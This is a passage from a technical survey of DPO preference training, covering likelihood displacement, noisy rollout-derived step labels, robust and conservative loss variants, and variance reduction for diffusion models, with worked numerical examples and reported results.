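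Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred output's probability during training. Earlier researchers had attributed it to limited model capacity, long outputs or interactions between many training examples. Razin and colleagues produced it without any of these, by training on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. They assigned the preferred and rejected tokens themselves, so labelling errors played no part. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. In OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

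They trace the effect to how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector and takes its inner product with a vector for each possible next token. A DPO update moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those two vectors are similar, their difference can have little to do with the preferred token.

In a small example, "No" has the vector (1, 0.2), "Never" has (1, −0.2) and "Yes" has (−1, 1), and training changes only the text's vector. The update direction is (0, 0.4). Per unit of movement, the score of "No" rises by 0.08, the score of "Never" falls by 0.08 and the score of "Yes" rises by 0.40. If their probabilities are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, the probability-weighted average score rises by 0.104. The probability of "No" falls because its score rises by less than this average. The probability of "Never"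 falls by a larger proportion, so the loss decreases even though the policy shifts towards "Yes", the opposite answer.

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues developed CHES, a similarity score computed from the model's internal vectors. It identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding a loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred output.

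That added term has another drawback when labels come from rollouts. If a label is flipped, the term trains the policy to imitate the worse step, and its effect doesn't weaken once the policy ranks the pair as labelled.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single update on one pair of complete responses raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. This is compatible with the displacement in the one-token experiments, because one update on a pair of complete responses is a much milder test than a full training run on two closely related tokens. The update also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, and the paper suggests that such spillover between examples could cause displacement in larger datasets. Spillover may add to displacement, but the one-token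 experiments show that displacement can occur without it.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO can move probability to outputs outside the pair, particularly those that were already likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also reports experiments in which probability moved to outputs unlike those in the training data.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows why the KL penalty doesn't prevent this. DPO starts from an objective that penalises changes across all possible outputs, but the paper proves that penalising changes only on the outputs in the dataset leads to exactly the same loss. Under this weaker objective, if some output outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every output in it, the best policy gives each output in the dataset at most $1/e$, or about 37%,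 of its reference probability.

The 37% comes from the KL formula. If $t$ is the ratio of an output's policy probability to its reference probability, that output contributes $t\log t$ to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability. This term is zero at $t=1$ and reaches its minimum, which is negative, at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. The total over all outputs can't be negative, but for a few outputs taken alone, lowering their probability reduces the penalty. The proof shows that such a policy has the same loss as the intended optimum, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a policy.

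Pipano and colleagues replace $t\log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, works like DPO with a separate beta for each output, equal to the original beta divided by $t$, so if the preferred output's probability halves, its beta doubles. They report that in tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, SquaredPO causes less displacement than DPO and performs competitively.

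### Whether a falling likelihood does harm

A preferred output that becomes less likely isn't always a problem. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, a hinge loss, and IPO, which uses a squared error to pull the contrast towards a fixed finite target. They tried six settings of each loss and used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models.

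Raising the likelihood of preferred answers did not reliably improve the results, nor did widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps coincided with worse answers after about 1,000 training steps. A quadratic curve fitted performance against likelihood with about a quarter less error than a straight line, which suggests that the best likelihood is in the middle. Models that gave preferred answers a high likelihood recalled facts better, while models that gave them a slightly lower likelihood produced more varied answers and did better on new prompts.

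Shi and colleagues also found two signs that the likelihood had fallen too far: a drop in the total probability of the ten most likely next tokens, and a drop in entropy among those ten, which means that probability is concentrating on a few of them. Both take little compute to monitor during training, including when the labels come from rollouts.

Their test prompts were mostly open-ended, with many acceptable answers, whereas mathematics problems have fewer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies in which DPO lowered performance on mathematics and reasoning, and notes that displacement can do more damage where only a few responses are correct. However, DPO on pivotal tokens raised phi-4's accuracy on MATH. For a reasoning step, displacement is harmless if the probability moves to the same calculation in different words, but harmful if it moves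 to a method that fails.

Step-level pairs may be especially prone to both flipped labels and displacement. Two candidates from the same prefix are often near-paraphrases, which tend to have similar values. Noisy estimates would therefore often rank them in the wrong order, and the candidates would also have the kind of similarity that Razin and colleagues associate with displacement. Requiring a minimum gap between the estimates removes many of these pairs, but not all.

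### Short steps and single tokens

When both outputs in a pair begin with the same text, the log-ratio for that text appears in both terms of the contrast and cancels, so the shared text gets no update. If a rejected solution has six correct lines and an error in line seven, the correct lines are therefore not penalised, provided that the preferred solution begins with the same six lines.

The remaining text may be very short, in which case a few tokens have to produce the whole contrast. At a beta of 0.1, fitting the K = 8 labels for A and B requires a contrast of 7.9. If each step has 100 tokens, it is enough to raise each token's log-probability in A by an average of about 0.04 and lower it in B by the same amount. If each step is a single token, the relative odds of the two tokens have to change by a factor of 2,800.

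Most of that change has to come from the rejected token. A probability can't exceed 1, so the log-probability of a preferred token that starts at 0.5 can rise by at most $\log 2\approx0.69$. The rejected token's log-probability must fall by the other 7.2, which means its probability falls by a factor of about 1,400. A flipped label in a single-token pair can therefore leave the policy with almost no chance of choosing the better token at that point. The log-probability of a long output can rise further because its reference probability is tiny.

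The CHES score doesn't help with these pairs either. It compares the vectors from which the model predicts each token of the two outputs. When the outputs are single tokens after the same prefix, the model predicts both from the same vector, so the score is zero for every such pair. Whether displacement occurs depends on the tokens' own vectors, as in the example with "No" and "Never".

### Overlapping pairs from one trajectory

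Some methods compare a step together with everything that follows it. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) study this in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* for agents that shop on a simulated website, do household tasks in a text environment and query databases. At each step of an expert's trajectory, a reference agent takes an alternative action and continues to the end of the task. The expert's remaining actions become the preferred output and the agent's become the rejected one.

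A ten-step trajectory yields ten such pairs, but they overlap heavily. The expert's last action is part of all ten preferred outputs, while the first is part of only one. If the losses on $T$ pairs have equal variance $v$ and an average correlation $r$, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{v}{T}\big(1+(T-1)\,r\big)$$

With ten pairs and a correlation of 0.5, this is $0.55v$, so the ten pairs are worth about 1.8 independent ones.

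Gao and colleagues propose hierarchical preference learning, which adds pairs of intermediate length. A language model or a simple rule divides the expert's trajectory into groups of consecutive actions, such as finding an object or cleaning it. For each group, the reference agent generates an alternative of the same length from the same starting point. Five rollouts from the end of each group estimate its value. Training begins with short groups and wide gaps in estimated value between the expert's group and the alternative, then moves to longer groups and narrower gaps. The expert's group is always the preferred one, so the rollouts affect which pairs are used and when more than they affect the labels. The final loss adds the group-level DPO loss to losses on whole trajectories, on the overlapping pairs and on imitation of the expert.

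They argue that groups of $k$ actions reduce the variance of the loss to about $k/T$ of what it is with either whole trajectories or overlapping pairs. The comparison with whole trajectories follows if groups from the same trajectory are independent, which is doubtful when they share a task and a history. The comparison with overlapping pairs doesn't follow from the proof. For $N$ trajectories, the proof bounds the variance with overlapping pairs by a constant divided by $NT$, and the variance with groups is proportional to $k/(NT)$. Both shrink as $1/T$, so the bounds give groups no advantage that grows with $T$.

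The theorem also depends on a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which gives later rewards less weight. In these tasks the only reward comes at the end, so $\gamma$ has to be close to 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a maximum reward of 1, the paper's beta of 0.3 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the formula requires groups of 637 actions, but the longest task allows only 30 turns.

The experiments are more persuasive. The table gives average scores over the three environments, with three runs per method.

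| Method | 1.5-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert only | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| DPO on whole trajectories (ETO) | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| DPO on overlapping pairs (IPR) | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| Hierarchical, groups of three actions | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| Hierarchical, groups chosen by a language model | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Training on overlapping pairs scored almost the same as training on whole trajectories, although building the data for the household tasks took about 750,000 model calls for overlapping pairs and 30,000 for whole trajectories. This fits the view that overlapping pairs with few rollouts contain less information than their number suggests.

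Removing the group-level loss hurt the hierarchical method more than removing either of the other losses. In a separate comparison with the larger model, dropping the staged order of training lowered the average from 67.8 to 65.3, still higher than the other methods' averages. The comparison doesn't show that lower variance is the cause, because groups also correspond to meaningful subtasks and the combined method trains on more kinds of pairs.

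### Noise inside the log-ratio

So far the contrast has been exact. An ordinary language model generates one token at a time, so it can compute the log-probability of an output in one pass, as a sum over the tokens. Rollouts add noise only to the label and the choice of pairs.

Masked diffusion language models start from an output in which every token is hidden and fill in the tokens in no fixed order, which makes the exact probability of a finished output impractical to compute. Developers instead use a lower bound on the log probability. This bound is an average over random levels of masking and random choices of which tokens to hide, so they estimate it by sampling. A DPO pair needs four of these estimates, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each of the two outputs.

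Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, analyse the error that sampling adds. The estimated scaled contrast is unbiased for the contrast between the bounds, but the loss is convex, so an error that lowers the contrast adds more loss than an equal error in the other direction removes. For a pair with a true contrast of zero and normally distributed errors of variance 1, the expected loss is 0.81 instead of 0.69. They prove that the bias in the loss is at most the average standard deviation of the estimated contrast, and that the added variance is at most four times the average variance of that estimate. More sampling therefore reduces both.

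This noise also changes what the policy learns. If labels favour A 69% of the time, the average of $\sigma$ over the noisy contrasts must equal 0.69. Noise pulls that average towards one half, so the true contrast must grow. If the errors are normally distributed and don't depend on the contrast, a variance of 1 raises the scaled target from 0.79 to about 0.94, and a variance of 44 raises it to about 3.4.

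Noise in the label and noise in the log-ratio need different remedies. A flipped label stored in the dataset stays the same on every pass, and estimating the log-ratio more precisely only makes the policy fit the wrong label more closely. Errors in the log-ratio are different at every update, so they partly average out, and developers can reduce them during training without changing the data.

Zhu and colleagues combine three ways to reduce the variance of these estimates in a method called variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO). The simplest is to take more samples per estimate. The second is to draw each sample at a different masking level, because samples at the same level share any error specific to that level. The third is to use the same masking levels and hide the same tokens for the policy and the reference model. Because the two models are similar, they make similar errors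 on the same masked text, and these mostly cancel in the log-ratio. Zhu and colleagues call this third technique antithetic sampling, though statisticians usually call it common random numbers.

LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, was trained on 350,000 preference pairs. The tests included GSM8K, HumanEval for programming, and Arena-Hard for difficult user requests.

| Masking levels × samples at each | Same samples for both models | Variance of scaled contrast | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
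|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2,184 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Before preference training, the model scored 78.6 on GSM8K. Training with one sample per estimate added 1.5 points, and using eight samples added another 3.2. Eight samples take about eight times as much compute in preference training as one, but Zhu and colleagues put the total at less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining. Spreading four samples over four masking levels gained 1.4 points over taking all four at one level, with no extra compute.

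Sharing samples between the two models cut the variance by a factor of about a thousand, yet it raised the GSM8K score by only 0.8 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.7. The variance of the contrast alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well the trained model will perform. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate samples expose the model to more varied masked text, which may help on some tasks.

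## Losses that allow for uncertain labels

The ordinary DPO loss treats every stored label as certain. It is a special case of a loss that accepts any target probability $t$ that step A is better than step B:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,t\,\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-t)\,\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Here $h$ is the log-ratio contrast of A over B. Each update pushes the contrast with a weight of $t-\sigma(\beta h)$, so the best contrast follows the earlier formula for repeated labels, with $t$ in the place of $q$:

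$$\beta h=\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A hard label sets $t$ to 1 or 0, so no finite contrast minimises the loss on a stored pair. Most proposed corrections choose a different $t$, while the others keep the label and change the pair's weight in the loss.

### Targets that depend on the estimated gap

Rollouts provide an estimated gap as well as an order. The simplest way to use it is to put it through the Bradley-Terry formula:

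$$t=\sigma\big(\gamma\,(\hat{Q}_A-\hat{Q}_B)\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly certainty increases as the gap widens. Arnesen and colleagues train debaters with this loss, using a judge model's confidence as the reward. Debaters trained with two versions of the loss won about 70% of debates against those trained with ordinary DPO. Nvidia researchers published a very similar loss, called Reward-aware Preference Optimization, at about the same time.

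If the gap $\Delta$ were exact, the best contrast would be $\gamma\Delta/\beta$. It would grow with the difference in value, unlike the contrast from hard labels, and only the ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ would matter. With true values of 0.6 and 0.5, the right contrast at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1. Setting $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ gives this contrast, as does setting $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = 1$.

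The two settings behave differently when the gaps are estimated. The loss is linear in the target $t$, so if training uses many fresh estimates for a pair, only their average target matters. At $\gamma=10$, the true gap of 0.1 gives a target of 0.73. With eight rollouts per step, the average target for A and B is only 0.63, and the best scaled contrast falls from 1 to 0.53. The average target falls because the sigmoid flattens as the gap widens, so overestimating the gap raises the target less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With 64 rollouts per step, the average target is 0.71.

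At $\gamma=1$ this bias almost disappears, because the sigmoid is nearly straight over the range of possible gaps. The average target at K = 8 is then 0.525, which matches the exact target to three decimal places. A small $\gamma$ with a small beta is therefore safer than a large $\gamma$ with a large beta. The smaller values make each update weaker, but the noise in the updates shrinks in proportion, so a higher learning rate can compensate.

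A stored soft target can still favour the wrong step. If A is the better step but four of its eight rollouts succeed and five of B's eight do, the target for A at $\gamma=10$ is 0.22, which pulls the scaled contrast to −1.25. The error is limited, whereas a hard label would pull the contrast down indefinitely. The formula also ignores K, the number of rollouts per step. A lead of 5 to 4 out of eight rollouts gives the same target as a lead of 40 to 32 out of 64, although the second is much stronger evidence.

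### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Mitchell, treats every pair's label as equally uncertain. It assumes that labels are flipped at a rate $\varepsilon$ and sets the target probability for the step labelled as preferred to $1-\varepsilon$. Training then stops increasing the scaled contrast once it reaches $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$.

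For A and B at K = 8, 31% of untied labels are flips. With $\varepsilon=0.31$, the contrast stops at 0.8 in the direction of the label, which limits the damage if the model memorises a flipped label. The limit is still loose, because fresh hard labels produce about the same contrast for this pair.

When labels for similar pairs conflict, smoothing accounts for the noise a second time. Suppose the program labels A and B afresh at every visit, and 69% of the labels favour A. The average target is already 0.69 without smoothing. Smoothing each label by 0.31 lowers the average to $0.69^2+0.31^2\approx0.57$, and the best scaled contrast drops from 0.79 to 0.29. Smoothing is therefore most useful where a model would otherwise fit individual labels, as in many passes over a small dataset.

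### Smoothing by visit counts

Xie and colleagues give each pair from their search trees its own smoothing rate, based on how often the search visited the preferred step ($N_w$) and the rejected one ($N_l$):

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{N_w/N_l+1}=\frac{N_l}{N_w+N_l}$$

If $\alpha$ replaces $\varepsilon$, the target for the preferred step is its share of the visits, and the optimal contrast is $\log(N_w/N_l)/\beta$. For example, twelve visits against four give a target of 0.75 and an optimal contrast of about $1.1/\beta$.

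The label has no effect in this formula, because A's target is its share of the visits whichever step has the higher estimated value. If the preferred step has fewer visits, the loss favours the rejected one. This can be an improvement, as in the earlier example of a step with two successes in two visits and a sibling with 12 in 16. The raw averages favour the first step, but shrinkage and the visit counts both favour the sibling.

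Whether visits measure confidence depends on the search rule. At each point, the search of Xie and colleagues takes the step with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,p(a|s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count visits to the prefix and to the step, $p$ is the policy's probability for the step with an adjustment for length, and $c$ is a constant that controls exploration. A step that keeps its lead in estimated value attracts more visits, and a step that led by luck tends to lose its lead as visits accumulate. To that extent a lopsided count is evidence.

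But the count also depends on $c$ and $p$. Suppose A and B have known values of 0.6 and 0.5, the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the search divides 64 visits between them. With the same evidence about the steps, A's share of the visits is about 0.88 if $c$ is 0.25, 0.69 if $c$ is 1, and 0.55 if $c$ is 4.

The policy's own probabilities are a more troubling influence on visit counts. If two steps have equal values and the policy generates one twice as often as the other, a long search visits it about twice as often. The loss then has a target of $\log 2$ for the scaled contrast, which at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the step's relative odds by about 1,000. Training would greatly strengthen the policy's existing preference, even though the rollouts gave no reason to prefer that step. Visit counts are most informative after a long search between steps to which the policy assigns similar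 probabilities.

### An unbiased loss for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues object that conservative DPO does not recover the loss that correct labels would give. Their robust DPO is built to do so. Write $L_+$ for the DPO loss when the label is correct and $L_-$ for the loss when the same pair has the reverse label. The aim is a combination, $a$ times the loss for the recorded label plus $b$ times the loss for its reverse, that averages to $L_+$ under random flips. Its expected value is

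$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b\big]L_+ +\big[\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b\big]L_-$$

The first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives

$$a=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},\qquad b=-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For A and B at K = 8, the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is 0.3115 before rounding, so robust DPO's division by $1-2\varepsilon$ scales the loss by about 2.65. The recorded label's loss gets a coefficient of 1.83 and the reverse label's loss gets −0.83. In the general loss, this corresponds to a target probability of 1.83. Robust DPO uses a target above 1 so that the effects of flipped labels cancel on average, whereas conservative DPO uses a target below 1.

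This cancellation needs many similar pairs. The update from a single stored label always has a weight of at least 0.83, however far the contrast has moved, and is just as strong if the label is flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that robust DPO moves faster in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. Their proof assumes a limit on the size of the parameters and implies that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO with clean labels, or seven times as much at this flip rate.

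The larger difficulty with rollouts is that robust DPO uses a single flip rate, $\varepsilon$, for all pairs. In the earlier mixed dataset, where half the pairs resemble A and B and half have true values of 0.7 and 0.3, the flip rate was 16% at K = 8. If a share $q$ of a pair's labels favour the better step, robust DPO behaves on average like the general loss with a target of $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.16 throughout.

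| True values | K | Labels that favour the better step | Effective target | Best scaled contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 8 | 69% | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 8 | 97% | 1.20 | no limit |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 64 | 89% | 1.07 | no limit |

A single flip rate corrects too little for close pairs and too much for clear ones, and a developer who collects more rollouts has to change it. It is also unclear what a correct label for A and B would be. If the correct label always favours A, the unbiased loss has no finite optimum. If it follows the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, it favours A 52.5% of the time, and random flips could only bring that closer to 50%. Rollouts at K = 8 favour A 69% of the time, which no flip rate could produce.

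Robust DPO does well when the noise fits its assumption. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. They also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) without adding any flips. Robust DPO raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51% over the starting model's, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. Few other tests use labels without added noise, although the researchers chose the loss's assumed flip rate of 0.1 by trying several values.

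### A flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the single rate with one for each pair, $\varepsilon_i$. Their loss, FA-DPO, is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p+\varepsilon_i\,(1-p)\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded preference, or $\sigma(\beta h)$ if the label is "A over B". Conservative DPO averages two losses, whereas this loss averages two probabilities before taking the logarithm.

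The difference matters most when the policy disagrees with a label. In the earlier example, where the policy prefers A to B with a scaled contrast of 2, ordinary DPO gave a correct label a weight of 0.12 and a flipped one 0.88. With $\varepsilon_i=0.31$, FA-DPO gives them weights of 0.06 and 0.11. A flipped label therefore does much less to undo what the policy has learned. But the weight is also reduced when the label is correct and the policy is confidently mistaken, so the label does little to correct the policy. If $\varepsilon_i$ is 0.5, the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the loss trains the policy towards the reverse of the label.

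Chowdhury and colleagues considered the same loss with a single flip rate and rejected it as biased. Xu and colleagues proved that it is consistent, meaning that with enough data and correct flip rates, its minimum is in the same place as that of the loss on clean labels. The two claims are compatible because a loss can have the wrong average value and still have its minimum in the right place.

The flip rates come from a logistic regression on the lengths of the two outputs, their probabilities under the policy, and the policy's log-ratios. Training alternates between fitting this regression and updating the policy. Xu and colleagues prove that the regression converges, but only if the policy already predicts clean preferences exactly.

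In their main tests, they flipped 10% to 40% of the labels with a logistic model of the same kind, though FA-DPO could use only the length features to detect the flips. With 40% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with FA-DPO ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 52% for DPO, 54% for conservative DPO and 48% for robust DPO. Random flips favoured robust DPO in the film-review test, so its poor result here suggests that it depends heavily on flips being unrelated to content.

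FA-DPO's accuracy was 67% with 10% of the labels flipped, and higher with 40% flipped. Flips that follow a simple rule may be easier to recognise when there are more of them. With the original labels, FA-DPO's advantage in answer quality nearly disappeared. On UltraFeedback, it won 66.9% of comparisons with the starting model, while DPO won 67.0%. On a version of HH, FA-DPO won 88.7% and DPO won 87.0%.

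For rollout labels, length is a poor predictor of the flip rate. The success counts are direct evidence of it, and the FA-DPO loss allows a developer to calculate $\varepsilon_i$ from them.

### Planning for the worst case

A distributionally robust loss does not assume a flip rate. It trains against the least favourable preference probability within some distance of the estimate. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to the preference alone and leave the prompts and outputs as they are. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimated probability $q$ that A is better and uses the target

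$$t=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The sign is always the one that opposes the policy's current preference, and $\rho$ sets the size of the adjustment.

For $q=0.69$ and $\rho=0.1$, the target is 0.54 when the policy prefers A and 0.84 when it prefers B. The best scaled contrast is then 0.17, compared with 0.79 without the adjustment. If $q$ is between about 0.35 and 0.65, the targets push the policy towards zero contrast whether it prefers A or B. The best contrast is then exactly zero, so DPO-PRO treats these weak preferences as ties.

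If $q$ is the share of $n$ independent votes, its standard error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, so setting $\rho$ to $1/n$ adjusts the target by one standard error. When $q$ is 0 or 1, the adjustment is zero and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. DPO-PRO therefore offers no protection for hard labels unless the developer smooths them first.

Kim and colleagues first tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback. They treated a reward model's preference probabilities as the truth, then added noise by mixing them with their opposites. Without noise, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO-PRO at its best setting beat the dataset's preferred answers 32.6% of the time by the reward model's scores, compared with 29.8% for DPO. At 30% noise, DPO and an earlier robust loss called Dr. DPO did slightly better than DPO-PRO on these scores, although Kim and colleagues claim that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level. DPO also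 did better than DPO-PRO according to a judge model, both without noise and at 30% noise.

DPO-PRO's clearest advantage over DPO on UltraFeedback came at 60% noise, where its best win rate was 24.1% and DPO's was 21.8%. This noise level mixes in 60% of the opposite preference, which makes the worse answer look better in every pair. It also puts every probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so with $\rho=0.1$ the best contrast is zero for every pair. A method can therefore win this comparison by learning less from the misleading data.

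The second test is closer to rollouts, because Kim and colleagues asked a judge model about each pair ten times and used the share of votes as $q$. The pairs were reward functions for allocating health workers' calls to mothers in a mobile health programme. When 30% noise was added, DPO's win rate fell from 55% to 45%, while DPO-PRO's rose from 35% to 64%. Adding noise should not nearly double a method's win rate, so these figures probably contain a lot of chance variation.

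### Reweighting and trimming

Another approach keeps the recorded label and multiplies its loss by a weight. If labels that favour A have weight $g^+$ and labels that favour B have weight $g^-$, Qu and colleagues show that the best contrast becomes

$$\beta h=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{g^+}{g^-}$$

The right weights depend on the aim. To strengthen the policy's preference for A over B, a developer would give less weight to labels that favour B. But to reduce the scaled contrast of A and B at K = 8 from 0.79 to the 0.1 that their true values imply at $\gamma=1$, the developer would have to give labels for B twice the weight of labels for A, even though the labels for B are flips.

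Qu and colleagues pursue the first aim with PACMR-DPO, in which a small network sets each pair's weight from the policy's log-ratios for the two outputs. They train the network without clean labels. To do this, they translate prompts into Chinese and back, then reward weights that lead the policy to rank the outputs the same way for both versions of the prompt.

They trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and HH with randomly flipped preference labels. A GPT-5.1 judge then compared each method's outputs with those of ordinary DPO. The table shows each method's win percentage, and the remaining comparisons were ties or losses.

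| Method | Summaries, 20% flips | Summaries, 40% flips | HH, 20% flips | HH, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 14 | 11 | 19 | 13 |
| Robust DPO | 45 | 52 | 45 | 41 |
| Dr. DPO | 55 | 50 | 61 | 40 |
| PACMR-DPO | 62 | 61 | 65 | 41 |

Conservative DPO lost more comparisons than it won in all four cases. On summaries with 20% flips, the learned weights separated the labels well, averaging 0.72 for clean labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On HH with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network could barely distinguish clean labels from flipped ones. A fixed weight of $\sigma(\beta h)$, which needs no extra network, did about as well in some settings and clearly worse in others. These tests involved only artificial flips. A network that relies on stable rankings would also have trouble with a completer's systematic errors, since the policy can learn those consistently.

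*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. The analysis covers log-linear policies, in which a step's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping a label then changes that pair's gradient by a fixed vector, beta times the difference between the two outputs' features, whatever the policy has learned so far. The defender can therefore calculate before training how much harm flipping each pair could do. One version of the method trims the most dangerous pairs, setting their weights to zero, and removes as many as the attacker could have flipped. A softer version only reduces their weights. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can move from its clean value. The limit combines the bias from discarding good pairs with the effect of the flips that remain.

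In tests of the defence against attacks on three existing preference datasets, hard trimming reportedly helps most when the flips are concentrated on high-impact pairs. Flips from rollouts probably follow the opposite pattern. They are most common between steps of similar value, which are often near-paraphrases with similar features, so trimming would keep many of the doubtful pairs and remove some of the most distinctive ones.

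### Calculating the chance that a label is right

A developer who has the rollouts can use the success counts, together with a prior over the steps' true values, to calculate how likely it is that the step with the higher average is really better. The developer then does not need to guess the flip rate or learn it from the text.

The simplest assumption is that a step's success rate could equally well be anything between 0 and 1. After $S$ successes in $K$ independent rollouts, the plausible rates then follow a Beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $K-S+1$. If $f_A$ is this density for A and $F_B$ is the cumulative distribution for B, the probability that A is better is

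$$t=\int_0^1 f_A(p)\,F_B(p)\,dp$$

In the running example's flip, four of A's eight rollouts succeed and five of B's eight do. A's success rate has a Beta(5, 5) distribution and B's has a Beta(6, 4) distribution, so the integral gives a 32% chance that A is better. With 0.32 as A's target, the scaled contrast moves to −0.76 and stops there. The training data still favour B, the wrong step, but only as strongly as eight rollouts per step justify.

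The table compares these targets with the sigmoid of the estimated gap. The last column replaces the flat starting assumption with a Beta(12, 12) distribution, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Successes | Sigmoid of the gap, γ = 10 | Beta, flat assumption | Beta, values near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 of 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 5 and 3 of 8 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
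| 8 and 6 of 8 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 40 and 32 of 64 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The Beta calculation depends on K, unlike the sigmoid of the gap. It also keeps ties, giving equal counts a target of 0.5. The starting assumption strongly affects the target at K = 8, and a developer can estimate it from how much success rates vary within a prefix, as with the shrinkage factor. The choice is especially important for pairs made from the best and worst of several candidates. Among five equally good steps, a gap of three successes between the highest and lowest is common, yet under the flat assumption, counts of 6 and 3 give a 92% chance of a real difference.

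If the prior is right, labels with a probability of 68% are correct 68% of the time. But the target measures confidence in the order, so it approaches 1 as K grows, even when the true gap is tiny. To make the contrast follow the difference in value, a developer can shrink the estimated gap and apply the sigmoid with a small $\gamma$. The Beta target also shares a weakness with label smoothing, because it allows for noise that averaging already removes when training repeatedly uses fresh rollouts for A and B. Under a flat prior, the average target is then 0.61, lower than the 0.69 from untied hard labels.

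None of the losses above uses success counts in this way. The closest is DPO-PRO, which counts a judge's ten votes per pair instead of successful rollouts. Comparing two Beta distributions is a standard calculation, however, so others may have applied it to DPO.

The calculation covers only sampling error in independent right-or-wrong rollouts. Graded scores need a different distribution, and rollouts that share text in a search tree carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If a lenient checker gives B an apparent success rate of 0.65 against A's 0.6, the Beta target's probability that B is better will approach 1 as rollouts are added.

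## What experiments on reasoning, agents and conversation found

Four studies from 2024 supply much of the direct evidence on DPO with estimated step values. Xie and colleagues take their preference pairs from search trees, as do Chen, Liao and colleagues in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*. Setlur, Garg and colleagues look for the step that makes a solution incorrect in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. For agents, Xiong, Song and colleagues compare each action with an expert's in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*.

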